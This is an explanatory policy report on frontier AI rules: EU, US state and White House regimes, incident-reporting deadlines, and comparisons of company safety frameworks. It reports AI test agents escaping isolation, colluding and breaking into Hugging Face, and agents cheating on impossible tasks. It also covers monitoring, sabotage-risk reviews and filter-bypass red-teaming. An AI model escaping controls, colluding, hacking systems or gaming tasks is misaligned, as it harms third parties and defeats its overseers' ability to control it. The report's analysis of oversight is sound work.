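The EU AI Act covers more models than any of the state laws. Its heaviest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the EU's AI Office can add smaller models that it considers dangerous enough. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever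 is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

The Act describes these duties only broadly, so a Code of Practice gives the details. A developer can show how it complies by signing the Code or by other means. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

### The promises

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, assess severe risks and reduce them. Twenty companies have signed, according to CSIS, which considers these commitments among the least demanding it studied.

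The federal government also tests models before release. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models, but the White House kept the framework private. In August, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy about this. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework. While the text is secret, nobody outside the process can map it to other frameworks or tell whether the government's tests repeat those required elsewhere.

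In late September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor that also assesses them, and an independent board committee that oversees everyone involved. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

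The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. The companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

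These deadlines are awkwardly ordered, because each company must hire an auditor a month before it must have standards to audit. With so little time, most of the standards will probably be written descriptions of existing practices. They would still help if they let the auditor see where a company fails to do what it describes.

The number of rules varies between companies. Microsoft has a federal testing agreement but isn't one of the accord's six signatories. Nvidia signed the accord, but it mainly makes chips, and few frontier-model laws were written with it in mind. OpenAI and Anthropic are covered by nearly all of the rules.

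The government can also act without any of these frameworks. In June 2026, according to CSIS, it used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models. This was a stronger intervention than anything in the accord.

### What nine frameworks have in common

CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI. Seven are on the list above: the three state laws, the Michigan and Massachusetts bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code and the Seoul commitments. The other two are California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators.

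The nine govern models in much the same way. In all of them, the developer writes a safety framework, publishes it (sometimes with parts removed), assesses its models for dangerous capabilities and takes steps to reduce the risks. All except Anthropic's proposal also include security measures, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

They disagree about what to govern. The table compares the laws of California and New York with the European rules.

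| Question | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | More than 10²⁶ operations | At least 10²⁵, or chosen by the AI Office |
| Which risks? | Weapons of mass destruction, crimes and cyberattacks without real human oversight, loss of control | These, plus large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights |
| Which harms? | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Much smaller harms also count, including a single death or a serious security breach |
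| Who has duties? | Developers | Developers, with light duties for companies that modify a model |

Some of the other frameworks place duties on more kinds of company. Those in Illinois and Michigan cover outside evaluators, and SB 1047 would also have covered companies that rent out computing power.

The difference between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations affects many models. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ and about 15 between the two thresholds. CSIS cites these figures and concludes that the California law would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. The law probably covers more developers, because outside estimates miss some models when developers don't disclose how much computing they use, as they seldom do, and because California also counts the computing used to refine a model after its first training. Anthropic, which CSIS doesn't list, published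 a compliance framework for the law in December 2025.

CSIS attributes the agreement on methods to the people involved. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice chair of another working group and co-wrote the report that California used as the basis for much of SB 53. State legislators coordinated with each other, and many of the same civil society groups took part in both Europe and the United States. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI commented on nearly all the proposals.

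Shared authorship explains the agreement better than nine separate groups reaching the same answer, so the agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. The four measures may still be right, since it would be hard to manage a model's risks without assessing them. But if the common approach has a flaw, such as relying too much on tests that developers design themselves, most of the nine will probably share it.

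CSIS is more optimistic and describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" that are trying different approaches. But New York agreed to copy California's text in December 2025, before the California law had taken effect, so nobody could have known how well it worked. When states copied each other's health insurance programmes for children, they could at least see how many children had gained cover.

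Frontier AI is also poorly suited to this kind of experiment. A state health programme mostly affects people in that state, so researchers can compare states. But the same few AI developers sell their models in every state. If Illinois makes them all hire outside evaluators, researchers will have no similar companies without evaluators to compare them with, and can only compare the same companies before and after. Even that will be difficult, because the accord's auditors will start work at about the same time.

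### One security breach under several rules

Suppose that on Monday 4 January 2027 a developer discovers that a model it was testing has broken into another company's network and copied customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $20 million. The developer has revenue above $500 million, used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model, and has signed the EU Code and the White House accord. (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which models reached systems outside their tests, according to Mascellino.)

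| Rule | What starts the clock | Usual deadline | If life is in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovering a "critical safety incident" | 15 days | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | Determining, or reasonably believing, that one has occurred | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Learning that the model was involved in a serious security breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
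| White House accord | Nothing specified | None | None |

Illinois uses California's two deadlines. If all these reporting periods started on the morning of Monday 4 January, the New York report would be due on Thursday 7 January, the EU report on Saturday 9 January and the California report on Tuesday 19 January.

But the California deadline may not apply in this example. Loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the damage must exceed $1 billion, which is 50 times the loss here.

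Otherwise, the breach counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke such deception. Staff may need several days with the model's logs to work out whether it was hiding its activity or simply used access that someone had left unsecured.

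New York uses nearly the same definition, so the same doubts arise, but a developer there can't wait for certainty. If engineers find good reason on Wednesday to believe that the model deceived them, the 72 hours end on Saturday, even if they don't confirm the deception until the following week.

The EU rules fit this case better, because a serious security breach counts even when nobody is hurt. Under the Code, the developer should also follow its first report with updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The main uncertainty is whether the rules cover a model still in testing, since the AI Act applies to models that a company places on the European market. If the model was an unreleased version of one already on sale, the developer would be wise to assume the rules apply.

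If a model broke into another company and stole its customers' data, the developer might have to report it only to the EU, or to nobody. Although the rules as written overlap heavily, the gap in reporting requirements is the more serious problem in this case.

The accord deals with this kind of event most directly. Its signatories promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The developer's internal team, auditor and board committee should all hear about the breach, but the accord sets no deadline for telling anyone outside.

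Leaders of the federal task force responsible for the accord tried to fill this gap in October by warning AI companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. One of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to give early notice of breaches and hacks. The task force has 120 days from 15 October, or until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Until it does, developers have to guess how long a delay the task force would accept.

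Now suppose the other company is a hospital, and the intrusion shuts down equipment and injures a patient. The developer's loss of control has caused bodily injury, so the incident qualifies in California. If other patients are still in danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California's 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and a dangerous equipment failure may not count as one if nobody has been hurt yet. A sensible company would call the hospital and the police anyway, but it is strange for an emergency deadline to depend on whether someone has already been injured.

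In Europe, the developer would have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days if someone died. CSIS concludes that the EU gives developers longer than most of the American bills do. That is true when lives are at risk and in comparison with New York's 72 hours, but the EU allows only five days for an ordinary security breach, compared with the 15 that CSIS reports for California, Illinois and Massachusetts.

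The company that suffered the breach has its own deadlines, and some are tighter. A bank would have 36 hours to notify its regulator of a serious enough incident. A company holding Europeans' personal data would normally have 72 hours to notify a data protection authority. Neither could explain what had happened without the developer's help, so the developer's engineers might spend the first two days answering the victim's questions before writing any reports of their own.

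### What the developer could file once

A California incident report must include only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same information, according to Gluck. A developer could therefore write one page of facts within 72 hours, submit it to both states, and use it to start the EU report. This is the usual approach of meeting the strictest requirement, and it works here because none of the rules forbids early reporting.

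The developer would still have to send that page to each authority, because neither state has to accept a report made to the other. California's law lets its emergency office accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict. This would be a form of mutual recognition, but it needs a suitable federal rule, and the task force has so far produced only a warning and a plan.

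Regular documents are easier to reuse across jurisdictions. A single safety framework can satisfy both California and New York, and with additions on topics such as manipulation, it could also support compliance in the EU. California lets developers put their risk summaries in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model. New York's registration and fee and the EU's required copyright policy have no equivalent elsewhere.

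Lawyers disagree about how much it helps developers that the two states' laws are aligned. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests that it may ease compliance for large developers, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the law as yet another unique state standard. Morrison Foerster's view is more accurate for the safety framework, which requires most of the work. The second article's objection applies mainly to the registration and the deadline, which matter less in a normal year but more in the week after an incident.

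### Who carries the burden

For companies of this size, the financial cost is small. California would require a developer that releases six models in a year to produce six public reports, one review of its framework and four summaries of internal risk. The developer would probably have written six of these 11 documents anyway, as system cards. If complying with all the frontier rules took 20 full-time staff at $500,000 each, it would cost $10 million a year, or about 2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.1% for one with $10 billion in revenue. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September, according to Basu.

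Smaller frontier developers escape most of the duties, although they must still report incidents and publish basic information about each model.

A company can hire more lawyers to compare definitions, but the engineers who understand what a model did have less time to spare. Those who investigate a breach also have to explain it to the lawyers, the victim, the auditor and several governments. This is a modest distraction in an ordinary month, but it could delay repairs in the first days after a serious incident, especially if each authority asks its own follow-up questions. Large banks have a similar problem and about as many incident reports to write, but they have more practice.

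The public bodies that read the filings may have a harder job than the companies that write them. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. If six developers each send it a summary every three months, it will receive 24 a year, which one person could read in a few weeks. But that person would also need to judge whether each company had tested for the right dangers and whether the results supported its conclusions. Even an expert might not be able to tell, because the office receives only summaries.

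New York is creating an office for this work and charging large developers for it, which should solve the funding problem but won't create more specialists. New York, California, Illinois, the EU's AI Office and the federal testing centre all need people who can evaluate frontier models, and so do the auditors that six companies must hire by the end of December. The developers want the same people and can pay them far more. Five thinly staffed offices reading similar summaries could easily miss something that one well-staffed office would notice.

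The state laws allow some sharing of incident reports. California can pass them to federal agencies, and New York can share them with other government bodies when it sees a need to coordinate. The two states could therefore agree to have one technical team read the reports for both, without waiting for Congress or changing what developers have to file.

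## Have frontier developers' safety frameworks improved by learning from one another?

State and European laws now require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, but each company writes its own. Developers should find it relatively easy to learn from these different frameworks, because the frameworks are public, the companies worry about many of the same dangers, and any developer can adopt a rival's safeguard.

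### From threshold to decision

A frontier safety framework is mostly a set of if-then promises. The developer picks a dangerous ability, sets a capability threshold (the level at which a model would need stronger protection), and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer should have particular safeguards in place before going further.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Testers can ask a model questions written by biologists, or compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. They have to work hard to get the model's best performance, because an attacker might find abilities that a quick test missed. Once a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic uses filters that block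 dangerous conversations, pays outsiders to look for ways around them, and guards the model's weights against theft.

Somebody then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide and report their decision to the board. Test results rarely settle this by themselves, because people must also judge what counts as "significantly help" and whether a filter that users keep trying to evade is adequate.

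### What the frameworks share

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed this kind of framework in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. They came from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
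|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a model in use | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When or how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

The number of companies was still twelve in early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. There are more frameworks than companies because Anthropic and OpenAI have each added a second one to deal with legal requirements.

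Williams and Freund also note that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, which was the first. As with the laws, this shared origin makes the similarities weak evidence that the common approach works.

The thresholds differ more. OpenAI has two for each kind of danger. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs full safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For biological weapons, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival released an equally capable model, a Meta model could fall back below Meta's threshold without changing, while an OpenAI model would stay above OpenAI's.

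The two thresholds differ in design, and it would be useful to know which gives better warning. But each developer applies its own threshold to its own models, so nobody sees both tested on the same model.

### How much good practice goes uncopied

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%), followed by OpenAI (33%), and Cohere scored lowest (8%). The median was 18%.

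The researchers then gave a hypothetical framework the highest mark any company had received on each criterion, and it scored 54%.

| Area | Median company | Best single company | Best marks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
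| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The gap between 18% and 54% roughly measures how much companies could have learned from one another but didn't. Even Anthropic could have gained 20 points by copying other companies. A framework that combined the best company's whole section in each area, such as Anthropic's on governance and OpenAI's on analysis, would score only about 38%, because the leader in an area usually trails another company on many of that area's criteria.

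Some of the best provisions come from companies outside the five strongest developers. These companies received 16 of the 65 top marks. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, promises yearly outside audits and has a committee of senior managers for AI risk. NVIDIA promises regular emergency drills. But Stelling and colleagues point out that ambitious promises are easier to make when a company is under less pressure to carry them out.

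The gap is largest in governance, where AI companies would have had little to invent. Banks have employed risk officers and internal auditors for decades, yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. By contrast, the researchers suggest that the ceiling for risk analysis is low because good methods may not exist yet.

Copying one another would not have helped the companies with everything. Nine of the twelve scored zero on searching for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%.

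The 54% is probably somewhat too high, because grading involves judgement and taking the highest of twelve marks on each criterion will include some that the graders set too generously. A provision that suits one company also may not suit another. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

The scores also measure companies' promises, not their conduct. xAI promised to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, looked at companies' wider safety practices and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta a point ahead. Still, grading errors would have to be very large to explain a threefold gap. A kinder explanation is that most of these frameworks were less than two years old, so the companies had had little time to study each other's.

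### Why companies revised their frameworks

Developers often revise their frameworks. Anthropic issued five new versions between February and July 2026. The table sorts some of the main revisions by their apparent cause.

| Revision | Apparent cause | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Its own experience | Full tests every six months instead of every three |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A new view of the threat | Looser: security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
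| xAI, August 2025 | Not explained | Looser: no firm promise of outside testing |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Perhaps partly law | Covers manipulation, but looser on monitoring |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Law | A separate compliance framework |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Competition | Looser: no promise to pause. Adds risk reports and public goals |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Law | A separate governance framework |
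| OpenAI, August 2026 | Incident | Tighter isolation and monitoring |

Anthropic's 2024 revision is a good example of learning, although it made a rule less strict. The company found that a three-month schedule forced its teams to keep running tests when they could have been improving them. A single framework had diluted the teams' attention, and Anthropic could fix the problem because it controlled the rule. A state law with the same schedule would have taken longer to change.

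Other changes are harder to defend. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that doubled the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 of its framework refers only to substantial acceleration over "historical rates", which is much harder to check. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several promises. OpenAI's first framework set up a team effort to look for new kinds of risk, but the current one has no equivalent. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may weaken its public text while improving what it does in private, but outsiders can't tell whether that has happened if the company doesn't publish its reasons.

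Clear cases of one developer copying another's safeguard are hard to find. In its changelog, Anthropic does not credit a rival for any change, but it says that safety cases inspired its 2024 revision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, a method that comes from older high-risk industries. Google DeepMind's framework also uses safety cases, and OpenAI introduced them in 2026, as it reported that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The companies may have taken the idea from one another or separately from those older industries.

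### When a competitor is less careful

Several rivals did adopt one provision in quick succession, which lets them relax their safeguards. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the 2024 version was much broader. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

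OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. The clause requires OpenAI to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Later that year, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to consider how much risk its model would add to the risk competitors' models already posed. Three leading developers had some such provision within about a year. They may have copied one another, or they may have had the same idea separately under the same commercial pressure.

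The case for these clauses is that a careful developer achieves little by pausing alone, because the public still faces its rivals' models and the developer has less influence over what happens next. The case against them is that they make each company's standard depend on the others'. One developer with weak safeguards gives the rest permission to weaken theirs, and each decision to do so makes the next one easier to justify.

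Anthropic went further in February 2026 with a new version of its policy, which it presented as the result of more than two years' experience (Anthropic, 2026). The new version dropped the promise to pause if Anthropic couldn't keep risks acceptably low, and turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might lower if rivals were careless, but now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful too.

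The second condition is very demanding because Anthropic must have strong evidence that *every* competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Suppose there are five such competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of meeting the standard. The chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So about two times out of three, at least one competitor would fall short and release Anthropic from the commitment, even in an industry where most companies were careful.

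Conversely, the policy says that if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so. This is a written promise to learn from rivals, which SaferAI's scores suggest the industry needs. But Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model while it catches up, and it needs strong evidence that the other company's safeguard is better. That evidence may be hard to get because companies keep many of their safeguards secret, partly so that attackers can't study them.

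Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they came to think that honesty about limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credited the company with honesty, but described the change as basically giving up on hard commitments. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will cite Anthropic's framework, the most influential one, to justify weakening their own promises, without adding anything like its risk reports.

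### Does the law reward vague promises?

California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which could discourage the specific promises that make a framework useful. A promise to test every model for 500 hours is riskier than a promise of "appropriate testing" because it is easier to show that the developer broke it.

Some of the companies' behaviour fits this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI have both separated their frameworks for legal compliance from their main ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's older Preparedness Framework also covers practices beyond legal requirements and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic wants to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the risks it considers most important, and deals with other legal requirements in separate documents. Anthropic says the roadmap of safety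 goals it introduced in February contains no "hard commitments".

This separation is defensible, since a document written for a regulator has to use the regulator's definitions, and OpenAI (2026) presented its new framework as an explanation of how its practices fit the law. But the separation also makes it less clear which promises a state could enforce. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains legally uncertain.

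The argument probably overstates the effect of the fine. A developer that makes 20 specific promises and has a 5% chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year should expect one violation a year. The first would cost at most $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. Bad publicity and lawsuits are a bigger reason to be vague, and both existed before the law. xAI weakened its framework in August 2025, before California's governor had signed the bill, and Anthropic cited competition as the reason for its February revision.

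Google DeepMind and xAI gave no clear reasons for the material changes they made to their frameworks in 2025. California's requirement to explain such changes is a partial remedy. The European Code of Practice goes further by requiring frameworks to include measurable risk levels, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. A company can't meet that requirement by promising to take appropriate care, though it can still choose an easy measure.

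### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past their isolation controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any person telling them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and around 700 joined the attack.

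Other companies could learn from this only if OpenAI explained it. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, and within days executives elsewhere in the industry were pressing it for details (Fortune, 2026). The full account came out on 26 August, 36 days after the disclosure.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company already had several of the right safeguards but hadn't used them where they were needed. Its software for reading a model's written reasoning and flagging suspicious plans covered much of the company's training and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. The tests also lacked the protections that OpenAI applies to its customers' models. In late May, one team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a related problem in early July did not understand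 what this meant.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Its researchers had improved the monitors with hindsight before making this estimate, so the version available in July might have done worse.

The industry already knew about the general danger. Anthropic had decided in February to cover some internal models in its risk reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of risks from AI agents used inside frontier companies, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took part. OpenAI knew about this type of risk but still did not monitor every test where it could arise.

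The incident had faster effects than any comparison of frameworks. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and was rewriting its safety rules by mid-August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests models of a certain capability that can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible, because many of the agents had looked for ways to cheat on tasks they couldn't solve.

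Despite these measures, another research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The pause suggests that OpenAI had become quicker to stop work, though the incident also suggests that its first round of fixes was incomplete.

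It is much harder to show that rivals adopted any of this. Anthropic's revision took effect on July 8, before either company had disclosed the break-in, and included a goal of logging all critical AI development work and using AI to check the logs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers monitoring and isolation during training and tests. Anthropic may have strengthened these after the news from OpenAI, but its earlier plans show that it was already working on similar ideas.

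The idea of slowing down is more likely to have spread from one company to another. In August, OpenAI wrote about pacing its models' capabilities when safeguards couldn't keep up. In October, Anthropic said it would produce a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*). On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The timing is consistent with one company's incident changing another's behaviour, but both companies' own models were also improving rapidly.

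Anthropic's pause came nine months after it had removed the promise to pause from its framework. It had kept the option to pause, and made that clearer in a revision in April. So a company's framework can be a poor guide to its behaviour, since xAI did less than it had promised and Anthropic has now done more. However, a pause in general release doesn't necessarily stop a company from training models or using them internally, and the July break-in involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

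### How well outsiders can judge the results

A developer that wants to copy the best safeguards needs to know which ones work, but companies mostly report on themselves. METR has done much of the outside checking and has found it difficult.

For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts to examine, and relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR found that, apart from the removals the report discloses, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

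METR's work did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so it provided independent evidence about what the agents did, but not about whether the new safeguards would stop them next time. According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and whether the planned remedies would address them. These investigations could take weeks or months.

METR also acknowledged that if its report was too damaging, other developers might not invite investigators in after their own incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. But an investigator that needs an invitation has a reason to be gentle, even if it is unpaid, much like an auditor that needs the client's next contract.

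Reviews of regular risk reports are a little more established. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work, and then received a revised version in March. In October, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report that deals with misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

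Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A rival that read only the public report could have copied Anthropic's monitoring, believing it worked better than it did. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report covers models past its threshold for automating AI research and leaves out important information, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one.

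### Learning from rivals and learning from accidents

The freedom to copy is the only one of the four conditions for learning from variety that frontier developers clearly meet. Their frameworks differ somewhat, though they share an origin. The developers have few measured results, and hardly any that an outsider could compare between companies. This may be why good provisions have spread so slowly. A safety team can easily read NVIDIA's promise of emergency drills, but the promise includes no evidence that the drills make anyone safer, so the team has a weak case for spending money on them.

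After the July incident, nobody at OpenAI had to argue that monitoring tests was worth the expense. The incident gave OpenAI a reason to use monitoring, isolation and safety cases more widely, but it supplied few new ideas. All three were already available, some in rivals' frameworks. If every developer had worked from one shared framework, fewer of these ideas might have been ready, although most came from older industries and OpenAI's own research.

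Relying on incidents would still be a bad plan. An industry can learn from a break-in that does limited damage, but by the time a successful biological attack showed that a filter didn't work, the harm would be terrible. People also learn from accidents mostly about the last failure, and OpenAI itself warns that future incidents may not look like this one. Other companies can learn from an incident only if the developer notices it, investigates it honestly and publishes what it finds. OpenAI says it will work with other labs on voluntary safety standards, which could pass on such lessons more directly, but an agreement to share results would matter more than agreed wording.

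Developers can also learn how well safeguards work without waiting for an accident. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company aimed to find ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It built an automated system, compared it with the outsiders' findings between April and September, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. Anthropic designed, ran and graded this test itself, so rivals have reason to be cautious about the result. If the same outside team attacked several developers' filters in the same way and published how long each took to bypass, safety teams would have much better evidence to learn from than each other's promises.

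## Would one standard-setter oversee frontier AI better than several?

Somebody would have to choose that outside team, decide which attacks it should try and make every developer let it in. A single national body could do all three. In 2026, members of Congress, AI companies and a British government institute proposed ways to organise this kind of work, and they disagree about how much power any one body should have.

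A good oversight system would spare developers duplicate work, have rules that are easy to change when the evidence changes, be independent of the companies it judges, and leave someone able to correct the main standard-setter's mistakes. These aims partly conflict, because a second standard-setter that repeats the first one's work may also catch its errors.

### One federal law in place of the states' laws

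OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed a plan that the company calls "reverse federalism". States would try out rules for frontier AI, and Congress would turn the parts the states agree on into a federal law, which would then pre-empt state laws on the same risks. States could still regulate other matters, such as protecting children and the environment.

The federal law would require developers to assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, would examine the most capable ones before public release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI was once willing to give the government more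 power. According to CSIS, it openly supported licensing for powerful models around the time of the first global AI summit, in 2023.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that the testing requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to evaluate models on time. If five developers each released six models in a year and CAISI could finish only 20 evaluations on time, ten of the 30 models would be released without a finished evaluation. Those ten would probably include some of the most worrying models, since unfamiliar abilities take longer to test.

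OpenAI says Congress should first give CAISI money, specialists and secure computers, and make evaluation compulsory only once the office is ready. A deadline for evaluations also stops a short-staffed office from banning models by never finishing. Congress could keep the deadline but let CAISI extend it when early results are alarming.

The patchwork of state laws that supporters of pre-emption usually warn about is small so far for frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers three states that have enacted such laws, California, New York and Illinois, and two of them require almost the same safety framework. The more alike the state laws are, the less work a developer saves when Congress removes them, so pre-emption would mainly prevent new state laws. Illinois added a requirement for outside evaluation that California and New York lacked, which it could not have done if Congress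 had pre-empted the states in 2025. OpenAI now wants annual outside audits nationwide.

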